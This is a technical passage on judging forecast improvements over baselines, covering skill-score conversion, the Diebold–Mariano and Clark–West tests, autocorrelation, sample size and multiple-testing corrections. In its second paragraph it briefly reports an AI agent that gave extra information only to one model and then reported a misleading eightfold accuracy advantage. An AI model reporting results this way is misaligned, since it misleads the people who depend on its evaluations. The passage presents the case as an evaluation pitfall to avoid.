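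The forecast and the baseline must also be scored against the same outcomes. Sitaula and Opitz criticize studies that smooth the share prices in the test period before calculating errors. Smoothing the prices and reporting only the best of many training runs can together reduce an RMSE of about 55 to about 34. Anyone who compared the lower figure with the RMSE of persistence on the actual prices would see a 36% improvement where there was none.

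Both forecasts should also use the same information available at the forecast date, unless the purpose is to test the value of extra information. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an AI agent that compared two models of an hourly series and reported that a decision-tree model's errors were one-eighth the size of a neural network's. The agent had given recent values of the series only to the tree model. A pretrained model's training data may also include the test outcomes. Shchur and colleagues ask contributors to declare any overlap between a model's training data and the benchmark's datasets, and they replace the affected results with those of a model that has no overlap.

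Unequal tuning can also produce a gap. On hourly data in *SynForecast*, a neural network trained for 1,000 steps instead of 300 had a scaled error of 1.192, almost matching the seasonal naive's 1.188. The imbalance favors the new method when an author spends weeks tuning it and runs the baseline on default settings. Both methods should get similar amounts of tuning, using only data from before the test period.

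Climatology should come from earlier data as well, because using the mean of the test outcomes as the baseline makes the method's skill score too low.

Using an average that ignores the season as the baseline inflates the skill score. Take a station where the temperature averages 20 °C in one half of the year and 0 °C in the other, with a standard deviation of 3 °C within each half. A constant forecast of 10 °C has an RMSE of 10.4 °C. Forecasting the average for the time of year reduces this to 3 °C, which gives a skill score of 71% even though the forecast uses only the date. JWGFVR similarly warns that pooling unlike cases can lead to overestimates of skill.

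### Converting a score to another baseline

Published scores often use a baseline other than the one a reader cares about. If two methods have scores against the same reference on the same cases, the reader can calculate the skill of one against the other. Let $E_A$, $E_B$ and $E_R$ be the errors of method A, method B and the reference. By definition, $1-S_A=E_A/E_R$ and $1-S_B=E_B/E_R$. Dividing the first by the second cancels $E_R$:

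$$S_{A\text{ against }B}=1-\frac{E_A}{E_B}=1-\frac{1-S_A}{1-S_B}$$

On fev-bench, Chronos-2 scores 47.3% and the statistical combination scores 20.7%, both against the seasonal naive. The formula gives Chronos-2 a skill of 1 − 0.527/0.793, or about 33.5%, against the statistical combination. Subtracting the scores gives 26.6 percentage points, which is the difference between the two methods' errors as a share of the seasonal naive's error.

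The conversion also shows how much an added input reduces error. On the fev-bench tasks with additional time-varying information, Chronos-2 scored 47.0% with that information and 40.9% without it, so the information reduced its error by about 10%.

The formula is exact for one series if both scores use the same error measure. It is also exact for geometric means of error ratios, because dividing two geometric means gives the geometric mean of the individual quotients. fev-bench uses geometric means but first limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, so its converted scores are exact if no ratio reached a limit.

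The conversion can fail badly with ordinary averages. Suppose A's error ratios on two series are 0.5 and 1, and B's are 1 and 0.5. Both have an average skill of 25%, so the formula gives A a skill of zero against B. But A's errors are half of B's on one series and double on the other, so its average skill against B is −25%.

For a series with a stable mean, the formula can also convert a score against persistence into one against Murphy's combination. The combination's RMSE is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ times that of persistence. A skill score of 20% against persistence therefore becomes 8% against the combination if $\rho$ is 0.5, and −13% if $\rho$ is zero.

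### Baselines with zero or near-zero error

If a product sells nothing during the test period or a regulated price never changes, the persistence forecast has zero error and the skill score is undefined. Such data are not unusual. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* uses monthly sales of an industrial lubricant, which include exact zeros, to show how common accuracy measures fail.

Tiny baseline errors are a particular problem when evaluators calculate the ratio of the method's error to the baseline's at each forecast origin and then average the ratios. Suppose the baseline's squared errors at four origins are 0.01, 4, 4 and 4, and the method's are 1, 2, 2 and 2. The ratios are 100, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and their average of about 25 makes the method look much worse than the baseline. Adding up the squared errors before dividing gives 7/12.01, or an RMSE skill of 24%. *An Interpretable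 Low-Rank State-Space Model for Multi-Horizon Simulation* (2026) averages ratios over origins, but treats the result as a secondary diagnostic because it is sensitive to very small persistence errors.

Adding up the errors before dividing doesn't help if the baseline is right throughout the test period, because its total error is still zero. The evaluator could exclude the series, but this favours the method by removing cases where it could not beat the baseline. If 20 of 100 products sold nothing and the method kept forecasting small sales for them, an average over the other 80 would hide this fault.

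Limiting extreme error ratios, as fev-bench does, keeps the affected series in the average but restricts their influence. In a geometric mean over 100 series, changing one ratio from 1 to the upper limit of 100 raises the average error ratio by about 4.7%. With a limit, the result depends partly on where the evaluator sets it.

A third option is to divide both forecasts' errors by the baseline's typical error from earlier in the series, when the values were still changing. This gives usable numbers for comparing the two forecasts, although neither number is a skill score.

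Whichever option evaluators choose, they should set the rule before seeing the results and report the number of affected series and the raw errors on them. The rule should also cover errors smaller than the precision of the data. If a station records temperature to the nearest 0.1 °C, a baseline RMSE of 0.02 °C is effectively zero.

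## Testing the improvement on one series

The Diebold–Mariano test, introduced in 1995, is the usual way to check whether an improvement on one series could be due to chance. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a robust t-statistic.

### The Diebold–Mariano test step by step

The test needs only the two forecasts' errors at the same $n$ time points. The evaluator calculates the loss differential at each point,

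$$d_t=e_{\text{baseline},t}^2-e_{\text{method},t}^2$$

and averages them. The mean, $\bar d$, is the baseline's MSE minus the method's. The next step is to estimate the long-run variance, which is the variance of the loss differentials plus twice the sum of their autocovariances:

$$\hat\omega=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\gamma_k$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance, and the autocovariance $\hat\gamma_k$ measures how closely loss differentials $k$ steps apart move together. The test statistic is the mean divided by its standard error:

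$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega/n}}$$

If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the test period is long and the autocorrelation is weak, this statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution. The evaluator rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level if the statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

The same test works for RMSE. Two MSEs are equal exactly when their square roots are equal, so if the long-run difference in MSE is zero, the long-run RMSE skill is also zero.

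This equivalence no longer holds when the evaluator averages several RMSEs. In *Observation-guided Interpolation Using Graph Neural Networks for High-Resolution Nowcasting in Switzerland*, Miralles, Nerini and colleagues (2025) calculate an RMSE over the whole map at each forecast time and test the mean difference. Suppose a method has RMSEs of 1 and 3 on two occasions and the baseline has 2.1 on both. The method has the lower average RMSE (2 against 2.1) but the higher MSE (5 against 4.41).

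The test uses differences because two forecasts tend to have large errors on the same days. Miralles and colleagues leave confidence intervals off their plots of raw scores because the weather is sometimes easy and sometimes hard to predict, which makes each score very uncertain by itself. Suppose the squared errors of each forecast have a variance of 10, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two. Their difference has a variance of 2 × 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 4. Treating the two sets of errors as uncorrelated would give a variance of 20 and a standard error more than twice as large.

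### A worked example

In an example with 50 monthly forecasts, each made three months ahead, the loss differentials have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 4. Their autocovariance is 1.5 at a lag of one month and 0.5 at two months, so the long-run variance is 4 + 2 × (1.5 + 0.5) = 8.

| Calculation | Standard error | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring autocorrelation | √(4/50) = 0.283 | 2.12 | 0.03 |
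| Using the long-run variance | √(8/50) = 0.400 | 1.50 | 0.13 |
| With the small-sample correction | | 1.43 | 0.16 |

Ignoring autocorrelation makes an unremarkable result look significant. The errors are autocorrelated because the periods the forecasts cover overlap. A forecast for March made in December and a forecast for April made in January are both affected by anything unexpected in February and March. Forecasts for March and June have no such overlap, because the June forecast is made in March. In general, the errors of the best possible forecast $h$ steps ahead are correlated only up to a lag of $h-1$, which is why the example stops at a lag of two months.

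Real forecasts are rarely the best possible, so their errors can be correlated at longer lags. Diebold and Mariano used the $h-1$ rule in their application, but they also checked that it held in their data, according to *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2025). Evaluators should do the same by plotting the autocorrelations of the loss differentials.

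The last row of the table uses a correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, from *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors* (1997). In short test periods the estimated long-run variance tends to be too small, because the evaluator measures the autocovariances around the sample mean, which itself follows the data. The correction multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

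and takes the p-value from a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. With 50 forecasts and a horizon of 3, the factor is 0.95. With only 12 forecasts it would be 0.79.

At a horizon of one and with no autocovariances included, the corrected statistic is the ordinary t-statistic for a mean. The four months of sales forecasts with a skill score of 10% had loss differentials of 24, 9, −11 and −3. These give a t-statistic of 0.62 and a p-value of 0.58, which is almost no evidence that the method is better.

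### Effective sample size

In the worked example, the long-run variance is twice the ordinary variance. The 50 loss differentials are therefore only as informative about the mean as 25 independent ones. If the autocorrelation is $r$ at a lag of one and falls geometrically to $r^2$, $r^3$ and so on, the sum of the autocovariances has a simple form, and the effective sample size is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=N\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

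With 100 loss differentials, the effective sample size is 67 if $r$ is 0.2, 33 if it is 0.5 and 11 if it is 0.8. In the worked example $r$ is 1.5/4, or 0.375, and the formula gives 23, close to the 25 from the direct calculation.

The relevant autocorrelation is in the loss differentials. A strongly trending series can have nearly independent loss differentials if both forecasts follow the trend.

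Forecasting more often within the same period adds less information than the same number of independent forecasts would. Miralles and colleagues evaluate their weather models on 240 start times, but these are three hours apart and cover only 30 days. If neighbouring loss differentials had an autocorrelation of 0.8, the 240 would give as much information as about 27 independent ones.

### Estimating the long-run variance

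The sum of autocovariances can be negative in short test periods. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that this happens frequently with forecasts several steps ahead. If the autocovariances in the worked example had been −1.5 and −0.8, the estimated long-run variance would have been −0.6, and the standard error would have been undefined.

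A common remedy is to give longer lags less weight. Bartlett weights, which fall linearly to zero, guarantee that the estimate isn't negative. The evaluator chooses a bandwidth $M$, the lag at which the weight reaches zero. With $M$ = 3, the autocovariances at lags one and two get weights of two-thirds and one-third. In the worked example, this lowers the long-run variance from 8 to 6.33 and raises the statistic from 1.50 to 1.69.

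Positive autocorrelation leads to an underestimate of the long-run variance, so comparing the test statistic with 1.96 produces too many false positives. Fixed-smoothing critical values correct for much of this because they account for the long-run variance being an estimate that depends on the bandwidth $M$. For 50 forecasts, the 5% critical value is about 2.14 when $M$ = 3 and about 4.8 when $M$ equals the length of the test period.

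Coroneo and Iacone also use an estimate based on slow cycles in the loss differentials. It averages the strength of the cycles that fit into the test period once, twice, and so on, up to $m$ times. Each cycle has a sine and a cosine part, so the critical value comes from a t distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. For $m = 3$, it is 2.45.

A smaller $m$ protects better against false positives but reduces power, the probability of detecting a real difference. In simulations with 50 forecasts and no autocorrelation, power was 88% with $m$ = 13 and only 36% with $m$ = 1.

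### When autocorrelation is strong

Better critical values help only up to a point. In the same simulations, one forecast uses a predictor but omits a constant, and the other is the constant alone. The size of the constant determines which is more accurate. Coroneo and Iacone increased the predictor's autocorrelation and counted rejections at the 5% level in 10,000 simulated test periods. The table gives their results for Bartlett weights, with $M$ set to the cube root of the number of forecasts, rounded down.

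| Predictor's autocorrelation | Equally accurate, n = 50 | Equally accurate, n = 100 | MSEs differ by 1, n = 50 | MSEs differ by 1, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 6.2% | 5.3% | 55.4% | 87.1% |
| 0.75 | 11.8% | 9.8% | 19.7% | 33.6% |
| 0.9 | 30.7% | 25.9% | 25.5% | 22.1% |
| 0.99 | 79.8% | 76.0% | 79.4% | 75.5% |

At an autocorrelation of 0.75, the test missed the difference in accuracy in four out of five test periods of 50 forecasts. At 0.9, it rejected equal accuracy more often when the forecasts were equally accurate than when one was better. At 0.99, it rejected so often in both cases that a rejection gave no information about accuracy.

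Autocorrelation is only part of the reason for the loss of power. As it rises, both forecasts' errors grow while the difference in their MSE stays at 1, so the better forecast's RMSE skill over the other falls from 29% at zero autocorrelation to 17% at 0.75 and 8% at 0.9.

This problem can hide a large improvement in real data. The paper evaluates forecasts of euro-area inflation over 44 quarters, from 2010 to 2020. One quarter ahead, an autoregressive model, which predicts inflation from its own recent value, had an MSE of 0.135. The baseline, the average of the previous ten years, had an MSE of 0.970, so the model's RMSE skill was 63%. But inflation stayed below its earlier average for years, so the baseline's forecasts were too high quarter after quarter. The loss differentials had a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.85, and by the formula above, the 44 quarters are equivalent to only about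 3.5 independent ones.

With $m = 3$, the statistic was 2.09, short of the critical value of 2.45. With $m = 12$, it was 3.67 and clearly significant, but Coroneo and Iacone discard that result because such a large $m$ leads to too many false positives. They point out that it may be harder to show that a method beats a poor baseline than that it beats one nearly as good as itself, because the poor baseline's errors are more persistent.

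They suggest running a unit-root test on the loss differentials as a warning. This test checks whether a series drifts without returning to a stable mean, but it has little power in short samples and can't replace judgment there. Kruse, Leschinski and Will (2016), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy under Long Memory*, extend the Diebold–Mariano test to loss differentials whose autocorrelation decays very slowly, but Coroneo and Iacone consider that approach unsuitable for moderate-sized samples. Newer sequential tests make no assumption about dependence, but they require the loss differentials to stay within known limits.

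### When the baseline is a special case of the method

Suppose the baseline predicts sales from last month's sales, and the method also uses temperature. The models are nested because setting the temperature coefficient to zero turns the method into the baseline. Persistence is also nested in any regression that includes the last value.

If temperature has no effect and the true coefficients are known, the two forecasts are identical, so every loss differential is zero and so is the long-run variance. In practice the evaluator must estimate the coefficients, so the forecasts differ slightly. But the mean loss differential and its standard error both shrink to zero at the same rate as data accumulate. Clark and McCracken (2009) explain in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons* that the ratio of the mean to its standard error is then not normally distributed, even in large samples. The ratio also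 tends to be negative, because estimating a useless coefficient adds noise to the method's forecasts. An evaluator who uses normal critical values will therefore miss many predictors that contain information.

Clark and West proposed a simple adjustment in 2007. It adds the squared difference between the two forecasts to each loss differential, which compensates for the noise:

$$f_t=e_{\text{baseline},t}^2-e_{\text{method},t}^2+\left(\hat y_{\text{baseline},t}-\hat y_{\text{method},t}\right)^2$$

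The method's error equals the baseline's error minus the difference between the forecasts. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$f_t=2\,e_{\text{baseline},t}\left(\hat y_{\text{method},t}-\hat y_{\text{baseline},t}\right)$$

The adjusted value $f_t$ is positive when the method moves the forecast in the right direction from the baseline. The evaluator divides the mean of $f_t$ by its standard error and rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the result is above 1.645. The test is one-sided because an extra predictor can't make the larger model worse when the coefficients are known.

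A method can get a significant Clark–West result even if it was less accurate than the baseline. If the baseline's MSE is 10, the method's is 10.1 and the mean squared difference between their forecasts is 0.5, the adjusted mean is +0.4. This could be significant over a long test period, although the method's RMSE skill is −0.5%. The result would show that temperature contains information about sales, but not that the estimated model uses it well.

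Clark and McCracken distinguish whether a predictor's true coefficient is nonzero from whether including the predictor improves forecasts. It improves them only if it reduces forecast error by more than estimating its coefficient adds. For forecasts one step ahead with constant error variance, estimated on a rolling window of $R$ observations, $k$ extra coefficients must explain more than about $k/R$ of the error variance. With one extra coefficient and 100 observations, the threshold is about 1%. The paper develops a bootstrap to test the null hypothesis that the predictors' contribution is exactly at this threshold, where the models with and without them are equally accurate. For anyone deciding which forecast to use, this null hypothesis is more relevant than a true coefficient of zero.

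In 2006, Giacomini and White instead compared forecasting methods as actually used, including the errors in their estimated coefficients. If the evaluator always estimates on a rolling window of the same limited length, those errors never vanish, so the two forecasts stay distinct and the normal distribution applies to the test statistic even when the models are nested. This result doesn't cover an expanding window, because the errors shrink as the window grows.

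Their framework also allows a test of whether one method's advantage is predictable. The evaluator tests whether the loss differential and its product with the previous loss differential both average zero. A method that is no better on average could still be reliably better after certain kinds of month.

*Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) cites a result by Zhu and Timmermann that the approach's null hypothesis isn't valid under rolling estimation unless dependence in the data ends completely within a limited number of steps.

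Their own paper deals with a wider problem. Two models can have different predictors, neither nested in the other, and still make identical forecasts if only the predictors they share are useful. Since nobody knows beforehand whether this is so, the evaluator doesn't know which distribution to use. Corradi and colleagues add a small amount of artificial random noise to the Diebold–Mariano statistic:

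$$\frac{\sqrt n\,\bar d+\eta\,\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_t z_t}{\sqrt{\hat\omega+\eta^2\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_t z_t^2}}$$

The $z_t$ are independent standard normal draws, and $\eta$ is a small number that falls towards zero as the sample grows. The noise becomes negligible when the two forecasts really differ, but dominates when they are nearly identical, which keeps the statistic normal. Adding it reduces the test's power somewhat and makes the result depend on the random draws, so two analysts with the same data can get different p-values.

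### A confidence interval for the skill score

To see how large the improvement might be, the evaluator can put a confidence interval on the skill score itself with a block bootstrap, which resamples the test period in runs of consecutive time points:

1. List the method's and the baseline's squared errors side by side for every time point, and keep each pair together throughout.
2. Draw blocks of consecutive pairs at random, with repeats allowed, until the new series is as long as the original. With 50 months and blocks of five, this takes ten draws.
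3. Calculate both RMSEs from the new series, and from them the skill score.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the skill scores is the interval.

Keeping the pairs together preserves the correlation between the two forecasts' errors, and using blocks preserves most of the dependence between neighbouring months. Resampling single months would remove that dependence and make the interval too narrow.

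Blocks should be at least as long as the forecast horizon, but not so long that each resample contains only a few of them. In a test period of 50 months, for example, blocks of 25 would leave only two draws per resample. It is sensible to try several lengths and see whether the interval changes much. In the simplest version of the block bootstrap, months near either end of the series appear in fewer blocks than those in the middle. Joining the end of the series to its beginning fixes this.

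An approximate formula gives a quick check on the result. If $A$ is the method's MSE and $B$ the baseline's, the standard error of the skill score $S$ is about

$$\frac{1-S}{2}\times\text{standard error of the mean of }\left(\frac{e_{\text{baseline},t}^2}{B}-\frac{e_{\text{method},t}^2}{A}\right)$$

Suppose the baseline in the worked example had an MSE of 2.5 and the method 1.9, giving a skill score of 13%. If the errors are normally distributed and autocorrelation doubles the variance here too, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. The 95% interval then runs from about −1% to 27%, which includes zero.

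Neither calculation is reliable under strong dependence. Coroneo and Iacone cite simulations in which the bootstrap was useful only when dependence was not too strong for the sample size. Wheatcroft found bias in resampled skill scores, so it is safer to base the test on the loss differentials and use the bootstrap interval only to show the size of the improvement. Pohle and colleagues extend such intervals to bands that cover several horizons at once.

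### How long the test period must be

An evaluator can estimate before the test whether it has a reasonable chance of detecting an improvement. Let $\delta$ be the expected loss differential divided by its standard deviation. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the required number of independent time points is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 is the critical value, and 0.84 is the further distance needed for the statistic to exceed it 80% of the time. If $\delta$ is 0.2, the answer is 196, which is more than 16 years of monthly data. A lag-one autocorrelation of 0.5 in the loss differentials triples the requirement to 588.

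In the worked example, $\delta$ is 0.6/2 = 0.3, which requires 87 independent points. Autocorrelation doubles this to 174, but the test had 50. If the true mean differential were 0.6, a test on 50 such points would detect it only about a third of the time.

Most people have a skill score in mind and no idea of $\delta$. The two can be linked if both forecasts' errors are normally distributed, average zero and are independent over time. The requirement then depends on the skill score and on the correlation between the two forecasts' errors:

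| RMSE skill | Error correlation 0 | Error correlation 0.8 | Error correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,000 | 1,090 | 580 |
| 10% | 720 | 270 | 150 |
| 20% | 170 | 70 | 45 |

Halving the skill score roughly quadruples the number of forecasts needed to detect the improvement. With an error correlation of 0.8, detecting a 10% improvement takes 270 independent months, or over 22 years. Few companies have monthly records that long, and a product may be sold for less than half that time. We should therefore usually expect a non-significant result when testing a method that is 10% better on a single monthly series.

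### Using the test to choose a forecast

In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015), Diebold wrote that the Diebold-Mariano test was intended for comparing forecasts, not models. Someone who has the archived forecasts of two weather services can apply it directly. Researchers more often hold back part of their data, forecast it with two models and use the test to decide which model is better. Diebold argued that models can be compared more simply and convincingly using the full sample.

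Hansen and Timmermann replied that the test would have had limited success if people could use it only on judgmental forecasts, such as survey forecasts, because these are scarce. Evaluators also have good reason to hold data back if they want to know how a method, including its estimation errors, would have performed in use.

It is less clear that the test should decide which forecast to use. A common rule is to keep the simple baseline unless the new method is significantly better. *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models* (Costantini and Kunst, 2018) uses simulations to compare this rule with choosing whichever model had the lower MSE in the evaluation period.

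Choosing the model with the lower MSE already gives the simpler model some protection, because a larger model has to overcome its own estimation noise to achieve a lower MSE. In one of the designs tested, this rule wrongly selected the larger model only about 20% of the time, like a significance test at the 20% level. Also requiring significance at the 5% level makes the rule much more conservative.

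The additional test helped when the simple model was correct or nearly so, especially with only 50 observations. In other cases it often made the forecasts worse. In a simulation of US output growth with 100 observations, the simple comparison chose the more complex model in 303 of 1,000 cases. Adding the Diebold–Mariano test reduced this to 58, and adding the Giacomini–White test reduced it to 3. The Diebold–Mariano rule hardly changed accuracy, with an MSE of 1.112 × 10⁻⁴ compared with 1.113 × 10⁻⁴ for the simple comparison. It produced the better forecast in 123 cases and the worse one in 122.

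The additional test sometimes improved accuracy. In *On the Usefulness of the Diebold-Mariano Test* (2011), an earlier version of the study, it did so in 34 of 48 designs with 100 observations where neither model was a special case of the other, and in 25 with 200 observations. The 2021 journal version also reports some gains in small samples, but concludes that the evidence against the additional test outweighs them.

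The 2011 version gives a reason to doubt the rule in principle. Two different forecasts are very unlikely to have exactly the same expected error, so the null hypothesis is almost certainly false before anyone collects data. Keeping the baseline whenever the test fails to reject it gives the baseline an advantage that the evidence may not justify.

The more time or money a switch takes, the more evidence it should require. If a new system would take a year to install, a 13% improvement with a p-value of 0.16 is weak grounds for buying it. If both forecasts are already available at no extra cost, the one with the lower error is the better choice.

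## Reading many single-series tests together

An evaluator with 100 series can run the Diebold–Mariano test on each. If the method and the baseline are equally accurate on every series, about five of the 100 tests will still reject equal accuracy at the 5% level. About half of these false positives will look like significant improvements and the rest like significant losses.

If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one rejects is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. With ten tests it is 40%, as *P values and the search for significance* calculates. The same article warns that choosing which result to report by looking at the outcomes biases that result, whether or not the researcher ran the other tests. Someone who looks through 100 skill scores and tests only the highest has the same problem as someone who ran all 100 tests.

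False positives also matter when some of the improvements are real. Suppose a method is better on 100 of 1,000 series and no different on the other 900, and the test detects a real improvement a third of the time. It will find about 33 of them. It will also reject the null hypothesis on about 45 (5%) of the other 900, and about 22 of those rejections will look like improvements. Roughly 40% of the "significantly better" results will then be false positives.

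### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The usual remedy is to require smaller p-values. The table lists the p-values from ten series in order, with the thresholds for three common corrections at the 5% level.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
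| 4 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| **Rejections** | **6 without correction** | **1** | **1** | **3** |

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with ten tests and an overall level of 5%, each test uses a level of 0.005. The family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false rejection in the whole set, can't exceed the sum of the ten separate probabilities, 10 × 0.005 = 5%.

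Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee with less strict thresholds. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The threshold can rise because each correct rejection leaves fewer null hypotheses that could still be true. Here the second p-value exceeds its threshold, so Holm rejects the same hypotheses as Bonferroni. If that p-value had been 0.0052, only Holm would have rejected the corresponding null hypothesis.

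The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets the threshold for each p-value at 0.05/10 times its rank. It finds the largest rank at which the p-value is at or below its threshold, then rejects that null hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. In the table this is rank 3, because 0.012 is below 0.015 while 0.021 is above 0.020. The procedure can reject a null hypothesis whose p-value is above its own threshold if a larger p-value meets its threshold. If the fifth p-value had been 0.024, below its threshold of 0.025, the procedure would have rejected five null hypotheses, including the fourth.

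This procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. The 5% limit applies to the average of this share over many repetitions. With three rejections, the actual share can only be zero, one third, two thirds or all.

*Controlling the proportion of falsely-rejected hypotheses when conducting multiple tests*, by Ventura, Paciorek and Risbey, compared these approaches, except Holm's, on simulated climate trends at 1,000 independent locations. Without correction, the share of rejections that were false was high when fewer than a quarter of the locations had a real trend. Benjamini–Hochberg kept this share below 5% throughout and detected almost as many real trends as the uncorrected tests. Bonferroni made few false rejections but missed many real trends.

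The right choice depends on how serious a mistake would be. A company that will rebuild its planning around any product with a statistically significant improvement may want Holm's guarantee. If it only wants a list of products on which to try the new method, it can accept a few false positives, because the two forecasts are equally accurate on those products and the company loses only the cost of switching.

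### When the series are correlated

The tests are rarely independent. If a method forecasts a cold winter better than the baseline does, it will probably do so at every station in the region. Correlation between the loss differentials of different series makes their tests reject together.

If 100 series consist of ten groups of ten identical copies, with no true difference on any of them, the expected number of rejections is still five. But the rejections come in tens, so the evaluator will see none with probability 60% and at least ten with probability 40%. With 100 independent series, the probability of ten or more rejections is only 2.8%.

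Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under any correlation between the series, but they become stricter than necessary. If all 100 series were copies of one another, Bonferroni would reduce the probability of a false positive from 5% to 0.05%.

The original proof that Benjamini–Hochberg limits the false discovery rate assumes independent tests. Ventura and colleagues simulated data with correlations similar to those in a real climate dataset and found that the procedure still kept the rate below its limit. A more general version by Benjamini and Yekutieli makes no assumption about correlation. It divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is 2.93 for ten tests. With this version, only the first null hypothesis in the table would be rejected. In the climate simulations, it detected too little to be useful.

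Even when the procedure works under correlation, it controls only the average. Correlated false positives occur together, so one set of results may have none and another many.

### Maps of "significant" grid points

Meteorologists often run thousands of tests at once, one for each point on a map grid, and put dots on the points with p-values below 0.05. The title of Wilks (2016), *The Stippling Shows Statistically Significant Grid Points*, imitates the sentence that usually accompanies such a map. In an invited talk the same year, Wilks argued that a result described this way is almost certainly overstated, because the researcher has tested each grid point as if it were the only one.

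Correlation makes the mistake more tempting because neighbouring points have similar weather, so false positives form patches that can look like physical features. Wilks warns that researchers then invent explanations for these patches. According to Wilks, meteorologists have known about multiple testing for more than a century, but many still ignore it. The recommended remedy is to control the false discovery rate, which only requires sorting the p-values and is not very sensitive to spatial correlation.

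The choice of procedure can greatly change how many points on a map are significant. Ventura and colleagues tested for trends in a measure of winter storm activity from 1949 to 1999 at 3,024 grid points in the northern hemisphere. Without correction, 941 points were significant. Benjamini–Hochberg left 338 and Bonferroni left 19. With no trend anywhere, the uncorrected tests would have produced about 151 significant points, so chance alone is a poor explanation for 941. But the uncorrected map does not show which points are false positives. Among the 338, the expected number of false positives is below about 17.

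An older practice was to count the rejections and test whether there were more than chance would produce. Livezey and Chen popularized it in 1983 as "field significance". If the tests are independent, the count follows a binomial distribution, so with 100 series an evaluator needs ten rejections for significance at the 5% level. In the example with ten groups of identical series, however, chance produces ten or more rejections 40% of the time. Researchers therefore simulate correlated data to find the right threshold, or replace the number of series with a smaller effective number.

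If there were no differences, the probability of six or more rejections in ten independent tests at the 5% level, as in the table of p-values, would be about three in a million. This is overwhelming evidence that the forecasts differ somewhere, even though Bonferroni identifies only one series. But the number of rejections doesn't show where the differences are, and a p-value of 0.0001 counts the same as one of 0.049. On the storm map, the field significance test gave a p-value below 0.001 without identifying any location. Someone who only needs to know whether the method is better overall can use one test for the whole collection.

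### Confidence bands for many skill scores

Corrected p-values don't show how large the improvements are. Pohle and colleagues address this with simultaneous confidence bands, a set of intervals wide enough to contain all the true skill scores with a chosen probability, such as 90%. With ordinary 90% intervals for ten independent skill scores, the probability that all ten contain their true values is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

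The procedure starts from the block bootstrap:

1. Calculate the skill score for every series.
2. Resample blocks of consecutive time points, taking the errors of all series at those points together, which also preserves the correlation between series.
3. Recalculate every skill score in each resample. The standard deviation of a series' resampled scores is its standard error.
4. Choose a multiplier that is the same for all series.
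5. The band for each series is its skill score plus or minus the multiplier times its standard error.

The Bonferroni version takes the multiplier from the normal distribution, using the significance level divided by the number of series. For a 90% band, the multiplier is 1.64 for one series, 2.50 for eight, 3.29 for 100 and 3.89 for 1,000. A band for 100 series is twice as wide as an ordinary interval, and a band for 1,000 series is only 18% wider than that.

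The sup-t version estimates the multiplier from the resamples. In each resample, the evaluator measures how many standard errors each skill score has moved from its original value and records the largest move. The multiplier is the 90th percentile of these largest moves. Correlated series tend to move together, which makes extreme moves less frequent and the band narrower. In large samples, the Bonferroni band is about 3% wider than the sup-t band when the correlation between skill scores is 0.3, and more than 10% wider when it is 0.6.

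Pohle and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni band for time series, although the sup-t band is better in theory. The bootstrap underestimates the standard errors when scores are autocorrelated, and the Bonferroni band's extra width partly makes up for this. Pohle and colleagues tested both bands in simulations where 24 methods were all as accurate as the baseline. The table shows how often 90% bands contained all 24 true skill scores, using the block bootstrap and uncorrelated scores.

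| Autocorrelation of scores | Time points | Ordinary intervals | Sup-t | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 15.8% | 75.6% | 80.9% |
| 0 | 400 | 24.7% | 84.8% | 88.6% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 14.6% | 70.5% | 76.0% |
| 0.3 | 400 | 20.4% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| 0.6 | 100 | 8.5% | 55.6% | 62.3% |
| 0.6 | 400 | 16.0% | 74.2% | 81.2% |

Using the block bootstrap matters as much as using the larger multiplier. In the simulation with an autocorrelation of 0.6 and 400 time points, even the Bonferroni bands contained all the true scores only 14% of the time when the evaluator resampled single time points instead of blocks.

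Many business datasets have more series and shorter records than this. With 399 comparisons, 100 time points and an autocorrelation of 0.6, the Bonferroni band's coverage fell to 45%. Calling it a 90% band would be wrong, although it would still be far better than ordinary intervals.

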